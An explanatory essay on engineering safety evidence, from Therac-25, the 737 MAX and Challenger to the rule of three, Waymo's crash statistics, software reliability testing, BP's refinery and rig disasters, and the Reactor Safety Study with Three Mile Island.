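A common mistake is to fix only the last accident. If the same injury recurs from a different cause, the earlier fix was too narrow. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its designers had left out the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines and relied on software instead. After an overdose in Ontario, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it modified the switch mechanism and announced a huge improvement in safety.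 Two patients in Texas then received overdoses because of a software error that appeared when the operator edited the settings quickly. The manufacturer told hospitals to disable one key on the keyboard. The next overdose, in Washington state, came from a different software error. The company agreed to add hardware interlocks only after that overdose, though they could have stopped the overdoses whichever error caused them.

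A good fix also has to reach everyone who needs it. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that applies to every US-registered aircraft of a given type. Whoever is responsible for a fix should count how many machines have received it, because the number of notices sent is a poor measure of that.

Some fixes make things worse. Leveson describes an airline with an excellent maintenance record that gave its mechanics a computer system to help them make decisions. Quality fell because the mechanics came to depend on the system and stopped taking responsibility. It rose again after the airline changed the software to give only information, and only when asked. The airline could correct its mistake because it kept measuring the quality of maintenance after installing the system.

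### Downer's explanation of airline safety

Flying has become much safer over the past half century. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024 but only one in 2023, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend.

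Good investigation and reporting are part of the explanation. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that people overlook another part, which is that airliners hardly change. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers have to calculate the reliability from models and shorter tests. Those calculations depend on assumptions, some of which may be wrong in ways that nobody yet knows to look for. By this reasoning, Downer says, such reliability should be impossible to achieve.

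He answers that manufacturers have spent about 70 years building variations on the same jetliner. Airlines fly them tens of millions of times a year, in all kinds of weather, and now and then there is a failure the engineers had not expected. The next aircraft is so similar to the last that the lesson from that failure still applies.

Downer has written about one such surprise. In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off a 19-year-old Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected any crack in the metal skin to open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets had joined up. The industry then changed how it inspected and repaired ageing aircraft. The lesson was valuable because thousands of other airliners had similar skins and rivets.

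If Downer is right, other industries cannot match aviation's safety by copying its calculations and paperwork. The world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, of many designs, so they produce far fewer surprises to learn from, and a serious surprise may be a disaster. He concludes that understanding why jetliners don't crash should make us doubt the safety of other technologies that experts call ultra-reliable.

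One reply is that engineers could do much better analysis. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) notes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. The paper proposes treating safety as a control problem, which covers accidents where no single part has broken. Designers can also build systems simple enough to check. Leveson contrasts two computer systems for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of very plain code, and its engineers could check it mathematically as well as run ordinary tests. The one planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines, too many for the more sophisticated checks of the time.

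This reply is right that analysis can find more faults than it usually does, but it does not fully answer Downer, whose concern is the faults that remain. Engineers who have fixed every problem they can find still don't know how many they have missed. His argument is therefore strong against claims of near-perfect reliability for a new, complicated design, but much weaker against a technology that can fail occasionally without disaster, because its users can build up the experience he thinks is necessary. Other industries can also copy independent investigation and confidential reporting, neither of which requires 70 years of similar products.

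Experience can also be lost. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds the 2024 blowout ominous because its cause was so simple and preventable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX looked like a small update to a design that had been in service since the 1960s. Boeing gave it larger engines mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

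*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so it lacked the new version's main weakness. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. Their written report left out that step and some of the most serious symptoms. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, had the same problem, and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

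Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. In December its engineers estimated what would happen over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not change MCAS. In simplified form, the calculation was

expected crashes = sensor failures per flight hour × hours flown by the fleet × chance that the crew fails to recover

They assumed that an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would be in service for 30 to 45 years and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover. They estimated about 15 fatal crashes on those assumptions. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later.

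Flights continued while Boeing worked on new software. Round numbers help explain why that could have seemed acceptable. If one in 100 sensor failures leads to a crash, fifteen crashes means 1,500 failures. Spread over 4,800 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 35 years, that is about one failure every 340,000 hours. But only about 350 of the aircraft were in service at the end of 2018. In six months they would fly about 525,000 hours and have one or two failures, so the chance of a crash before the fix would be under 2%.

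That result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of all crews failed to recover, the same calculation would give 0.8 expected crashes in six months. By December two crews had faced the fault in service, and one of them had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, the chance of a crash in the first two cases would be about 2%. Two cases are very few, and the FAA could hope that pilots would do better after its directive. But those cases were the only direct evidence from real flights, and they pointed to a much higher risk.

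On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the tail motor, as the directive advised, but at high speed they could not move the tail enough by hand. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, with software that compares both sensors and gives pilots more control.

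Investigators had identified MCAS as a likely cause within weeks of the first crash. The temporary fix left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to deal with it in an emergency, and it failed. MCAS's reliance on one sensor also limits how much the case supports Downer. Engineers have long known not to let a single failure cause a disaster, so an ordinary analysis could have caught this fault before anyone flew on the plane.

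### Getting used to warning signs

People can also stop taking a warning seriously after seeing it many times. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas damaged one of the rings. The design did not allow for any such damage, but engineers studied it and decided that enough rubber remained for safety. They found more damage on later flights, but the shuttle returned each time, and they came to regard some damage as normal. Vaughan found that the people involved were mostly following NASA's accepted procedures and did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives. Kroll and colleagues note that some people in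 NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but the organisation as a whole did not put that knowledge together.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them, and the launch went ahead the next morning in air just above freezing. The engineers had trouble proving their point, partly because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place on both warm and cold days. The pattern is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included. The presidential commission on the accident found damage on all four flights when the joints were at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above.

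A team can protect itself by writing down, before it starts, how much damage would make it stop. If it sets the limit only after damage has occurred, it will be tempted to set it just above the damage so far.

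## Working out what a safe record proves

The space shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster, and the crew returned safely each time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights were too few to show who was right, or even to rule out a chance of 1 in 10.

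### The rule of three

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights is 8%, which is lucky but hardly incredible. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

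(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For the shuttle's 24 flights, that is about 1 in 8. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

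This bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. People often misread it as an estimate of the failure rate, or as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure, that each trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear, and that future use will resemble the trials. An asbestos factory could have met the first and third conditions and still had a clean record for 20 years because the harm had not yet appeared.

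Failures in the record raise the bound to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two.

### How far cars must drive without a death

Two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the answer:

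3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. That record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

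Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the true difference were only 5%, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distances needed to compare injury rates are much shorter. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury could be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 161 million miles would probably be enough to reveal a 20% improvement.

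Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies, and regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. So most of the direct evidence about deaths has to come from roads where people are already exposed to the risk.

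### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

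Waymo must report even light contact to the federal road safety regulator, while human drivers often settle a minor crash without calling the police, so the comparison concentrates on crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag. To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police reports and mileage from the counties where its taxis operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because the government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

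These choices affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The local human crash rate matters even more. Waymo's injury crash rates in Los Angeles (0.86) and San Francisco (0.67) were fairly similar, but the human rate was 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

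A taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, which could lower Waymo's injury count. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Airbags go off whether or not the taxi is empty, and crashes that set one off were also down by 82%, with no correction for unreported crashes.

None of these problems is nearly large enough to cancel the result. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, the estimated human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and also reports a large difference, with 81% fewer injury crashes. It found slightly more crashes of all kinds in Austin, but the sample there was small.

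The human rate includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow Waymo, because those drivers are already on its streets. But having a lower rate doesn't show that a Waymo taxi drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

### The record on deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference. Journalists disagree about how much that matters. Zipper (2026) published *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that injuries and airbag crashes are common enough to establish this for Waymo's cars, though not for other companies'.

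According to The Argument, Waymos had been in two fatal crashes by early 2026. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the motorcyclist. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third fatal crash, in Dallas in August, in which a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

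With so few deaths, the answer depends on how people count them. Suppose the first two deaths were the only ones before July 2026. If neither counts against Waymo, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate for human drivers in 2013. If both count in full, the bound is 2.3, about twice the human rate. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 of a death.

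It is also easy to compare numbers that measure different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two fatal-crash involvements, one for each car. The Argument points out that Zipper used deaths per mile for human drivers and fatal-crash involvements per mile for Waymo, which made Waymo look worse than it was.

The Argument is right that the injury data are strong evidence. They also give reason to expect fewer deaths, since crashes that injure people and crashes that kill them often begin the same way. But this is an inference about causes that the count of deaths does not yet confirm. As further support, Waymo offers a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.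 This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a set of crashes by human drivers cannot include those that only a driverless car would cause.

### Taken off the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, on 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In another incident Sataua reports, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway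 operations of its self-driving cars*.

No one could have foreseen this from the 82% figure. It compares Waymo with human drivers on ordinary streets, because the company has not driven enough on freeways for a separate comparison. If, say, 1% of its miles had been on freeways, its freeway record would be 2.7 million miles. By the rule of three, 2.7 million miles without a death would not rule out a death rate about 100 times the human one.

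The incidents would not have appeared in a count of injuries, since Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. They were near misses at most, but they showed the regulator, before anyone was injured, that an earlier fix had failed. Waymo had paused freeway rides and made changes in response to similar incidents in May. It gradually brought the rides back from late July, and the cars then drove into construction zones again.

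There is too little evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. The city record is still good evidence about city streets, where the taxis continue to operate.

Weather and staffing matter as well as roads. Waymo's data include almost no driving in snow. Remote staff also help when a car can't handle a situation, so the record reflects both the cars and the staff. If Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more remote staff, the old record would be a weaker guide to future safety, even if the software stayed the same. A simple check is to list the conditions of the planned use and find out how much of the record comes from each.

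### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Car crashes are common enough that a few hundred million miles of driving can reveal a good deal about safety. Aircraft designers have a much harder target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate that software has a failure rate anywhere near that low.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, both at NASA, wrote "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". The basic obstacle is the rule of three, by which showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is over 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once.

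Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this problem. Engineers can correct errors as testing reveals them and extrapolate from the improvement, but they have to extrapolate to failure rates far below any they have observed. Separate teams can also write their own versions of the same program, which run side by side so that the system can keep working if one fails. Suppose each of two versions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Testing each version would take only 300,000 hours, which 100 computers could do in about four months.

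The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases, and different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so the problem itself can produce a common-cause failure. To measure how often two versions fail together, engineers would have to run the pair for billions of hours, which is what they were trying to avoid.

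Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in "Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems". They used Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revise it as evidence arrives. In their model, if someone starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of doing so again for another 1,000 hours. The person could be 95% confident of only about 53 more hours without failure.

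A strong prior can support a much bigger claim, but then most of the support comes from the prior. In a simple version of the model, a test with no failures adds its own length to the time that the program has an even chance of surviving. To end a 1,000-hour test with an even chance of surviving a million further hours, someone would have to start it with an even chance of surviving 999,000, so the test would contribute a tenth of one percent of the final figure.

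These results do not mean that the software is unreliable, because testing couldn't prove a program free of dangerous errors even if it had none. Engineers have to get the rest of their confidence elsewhere, for example from mathematical proof, a simple design, or the long service experience that airliners have.

### What an update does to the old record

All these calculations assume that people will use the same system they tested. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini making this point about the RAND calculation, which assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's cars do change, and Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

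A new brake pad that is 1% thinner will probably perform much like the old one, but changing one line of code can make a program fail every time in a situation it used to handle perfectly. An update can put that fault into every car overnight.

Restarting the mile count from zero after each update would be too strict, though. If a new version had driven 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. A company that updates its software every few months could never show its cars were safe on that measure.

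Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and says that splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total. This seems true, since the company had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and drove another 144 million in the next nine months. Waymo says it uses separate tests, not the pooled record, to decide whether a new version is ready.

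Counting injuries partly solves this problem. At the pace of those nine months, the fleet covers 20 million miles in about six weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 13. If an update eliminated Waymo's advantage, the injury count would show it within weeks, but only after more people had been hurt.

Bayesian methods make it possible to give an old record partial credit. Imagine that a new version has 6 injury crashes in its first 5 million miles, a rate of 1.2 per million. The old versions had about 182 in 271 million miles. One simple method multiplies the old crashes and the old miles by the same weight, and then adds the new ones:

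| Weight given to the old record | Crashes ÷ millions of miles | Estimated rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 188 ÷ 276 | 0.68 |
| One tenth | 24.2 ÷ 32.1 | 0.75 |
| None | 6 ÷ 5 | 1.20 |

Counting the old miles in full almost hides a possible problem, while ignoring them makes six crashes that may be bad luck look like a sharp decline in safety. The right weight can't be calculated from the mileage and crashes alone, because it depends on what changed and whether the change could affect the harm. A company can check its judgement by seeing how well each past version's record predicted the next version's. Boeing gave too much weight to an old record when it cited the tanker's MCAS as evidence for the safety of the 737 MAX.

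The Bayesian approach requires people to state how much weight they give their prior beliefs, so others can challenge it. The danger is that a confident prior can outweigh a small amount of unfavorable evidence.

### Harms too rare to appear in the record

Most of a technology's risk can be missing from its accident records, even if the records are perfect and the technology never changes. Suppose ordinary accidents with a technology do a total of 100 units of harm a year, measured in deaths or dollars. Each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does 1,000,000 units of harm.

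The chance of 50 years without the disaster is 0.999^50, or about 95%. So after half a century, nearly everyone who studied the record would see steady harm of 100 a year and nothing worse. The expected harm is much higher:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 + 100 = 1,100 a year

The disaster accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100, so the record omits about 91% of the expected harm. If the disaster did happen once in those 50 years, the record would overstate the expected harm, with an average of 20,100 a year.

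Waiting for more data helps little. By the rule of three, 50 years without a disaster show only that its yearly chance is probably below about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without one. If the disaster would kill everyone who might study the record, any record that people can still study will be free of it.

Judging managers by a record like this can also reward the wrong decision. Suppose they introduce a change that halves the ordinary accidents but doubles the chance of the disaster. The harm they can see falls from 100 to 50 a year, and they may well get a bonus for it, even though the total expected harm rises from 1,100 to 2,050.

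### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In 2004 BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, had the lowest rate of recorded worker injuries in its history, well below the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005 workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and formed a cloud that exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. Many of the dead were in or around temporary office trailers that managers had placed near the stack.

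The injury rate mostly measured falls, cuts, strained backs and similar injuries. Gloves, handrails and reminders to be careful can reduce those, but they won't stop a tower from overflowing. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

There was better evidence than the injury rate. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. Accidents at the refinery had also killed three people in 2004, the year of the record low injury rate. The rate can fall in such a year because a death and a cut hand each count as one case.

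Five years later, on 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. That day the crew ran a pressure test to check that the well was sealed. The readings were abnormal, but the crew and BP's supervisors explained them away and carried on. That evening oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. Because its overall injury figures had been so good, Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis.

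The crew went seven years without a lost working day. That was a real achievement, but they could have gone another seven without a sprained ankle and learned nothing about whether the next well would hold.

Common, minor harms are a good guide to rare, major ones only if they share causes. They largely do on the roads, where better braking prevents both bruises and deaths, but mostly don't on an oil rig. Rig managers who want early warning of an explosion need to count events that can lead to one, such as leaks, abnormal pressure tests, unanswered alarms, and overdue repairs to safety equipment. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting such events.

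The same test shows a limit to Waymo's injury figures. They are a good guide to ordinary fatal crashes, which happen one at a time, but not to cyberattacks, which Kalra and Paddock also mention. Fewer collisions at junctions would not make an attack less likely, and someone who took control of the whole fleet could cause hundreds of crashes within minutes.

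## Predicting harm from a model and judging how far to trust it

By 1975 American power reactors of the main types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and none had suffered a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, the chance of a meltdown was therefore probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. But a rate just below that limit would still have meant more than one meltdown a year among the 100 reactors expected by 1980. Anyone who wanted a more useful estimate without waiting for accidents had to build a risk model.

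### How to build a risk model

The modeller begins by listing the hazards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full risk model of a nuclear power station, listed few hazards because nearly all the dangerous material is in the fuel. The study concluded that a large amount could escape only if the fuel melted. Fuel can melt even after the reactor is shut down, because it keeps giving off heat that has to be removed.

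The modeller next builds an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as a storm that cuts off the station's power supply. At each safety system that should respond, the tree splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. A full set of trees contains thousands of routes, and the modeller looks for the ones that end in a meltdown.

To find out how likely a system is to fail, the modeller draws a fault tree, which starts with a failure, such as a pump that delivers no water, and works back to everything that could cause it. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), engineers at Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for American ballistic missiles. Fault trees are useful because they can give a failure rate for a system that has never failed, as long as there are records of how often its parts fail.

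Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts to start a pump, it fails 4 times because of its motor, 3 times because a valve sticks, and 3 times because someone left it wrongly set after maintenance. Any one of these faults is enough to stop it, so the modeller adds them and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. (Adding slightly overstates the total, because two faults can occur together, but with small numbers the error is tiny.) If the station has two such pumps and needs only one, both have to fail before there is trouble. The modeller then multiplies:

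1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that the station loses outside power once every 10 years, and that one time in 10 the power does not return soon enough to help. The chance of a meltdown by this route is

1/10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

The modeller repeats this for every other route and adds up the results.

### One cause, two broken pumps

Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the pumps fail independently. They may not, because a worker could set both wrongly, a flood could disable both, or both could contain the same faulty part.

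Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops every pump at once. Then the chance of a shared failure is a tenth of 1 in 100, or 0.001. The other nine tenths are independent, so the chance that both pumps fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Together these make

0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

This is almost 11 times the figure for independent pumps, and the chance of a meltdown by this route rises in proportion, from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 92,500 per year. Adding more pumps doesn't help much:

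| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The third pump is nearly useless because it does nothing about the shared cause. A pump of a different make, in another room and maintained by a different crew, would be better. It is hard to know that the shared fraction is a tenth rather than a fiftieth or a third, because few stations have enough double failures to count.

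In the late 1960s, reactor makers and regulators argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, called the company's estimate "nonsense". A defect shared by the shutdown relays at a West German reactor had already disabled them. Because a shared defect can disable backups together, judging an estimate as low as General Electric's requires checking what the backups have in common.

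### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had been trying for years to estimate how likely a serious accident was. In 1957 it published a study in which the worst hypothetical accident would kill 3,400 people, but its only estimate of the likelihood came from a poll of experts, who guessed around 1 in a million per reactor-year. For an update in 1965, the AEC obtained two estimates but published neither. One was that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, and the other ranged from once in 100 million to once in 10 quadrillion reactor-years.

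In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents more thoroughly. He had about 60 people, three years and $4 million. The AEC wanted to reassure the public, and its leaders expected him to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event.

His team estimated 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 50 times higher. With 100 reactors, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. The team also concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the station. It put the yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

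The study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, was most useful for its findings about causes. Rasmussen's team found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures than from the dramatic accidents regulators had concentrated on, such as the sudden rupture of a huge pipe.

The team conceded that nobody could prove it had included every important accident, but doubted that it had missed one that would change the total much. It also warned against multiplying its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because later reactors would be different and probably safer.

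### What the Lewis review found

The study's executive summary compared nuclear accidents with plane crashes, fires and hurricanes, and made reactors look very safe. After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticised much of what Rasmussen's team had done with it.

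The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, which would put the rate between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reviewers said 5 was too small but they couldn't calculate the right number. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred. In places it had derived a whole range of failure rates from a few data points. It had also "smoothed" its results by moving some probability between neighbouring categories of accident, which the reviewers called "plain wrong" even though it made reactors look slightly more dangerous.

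The treatment of common-cause failure was inadequate, and the reviewers did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They could point to a recent fire at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around a bundle of cables, which disabled several safety systems whose cables ran through the same place. But the operators kept the fuel covered by using pumps intended for other jobs, and Rasmussen's team had given people almost no credit for such improvisation. The reviewers therefore could not say whether the estimate of total risk was too high or too low.

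The reviewers also accepted that no risk model can be complete, so what matters is whether the missing accidents add much to the total risk. They disagreed about this. No one had found a new accident sequence large enough to double the total, but some had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that this method could ever give high confidence in a meltdown rate far below what experience alone had established.

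Von Hippel's doubt is the hardest to answer. When the study came out, the record could support a figure of 1 in 67, and the model's estimate was 300 times lower. Confidence in the lower figure depended entirely on the fault trees being nearly complete.

The industry-funded *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most, and were probably too pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) sided with Lewis, and on 18 January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. It told its staff that they could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but should not estimate absolute failure rates without adequate data.

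Using a model to rank systems by risk is safer than using it to predict the amount of harm, because many errors cancel out in a comparison. If a modeller assumes every pump is twice as reliable as it is, the model may still rank two similar pumping systems correctly, but its predicted number of meltdowns will be wrong.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. Valves that someone had left shut blocked the backup supply for the first eight minutes. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, and water drained from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and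 about half the fuel melted.

The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to the risk. Six months before it happened, Lewis's group had complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to accidents of this kind. A good model had existed for more than three years by then, but people had spent most of that time arguing about its least reliable number. Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk models, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history also by Wellock, credits the accident with saving the method.

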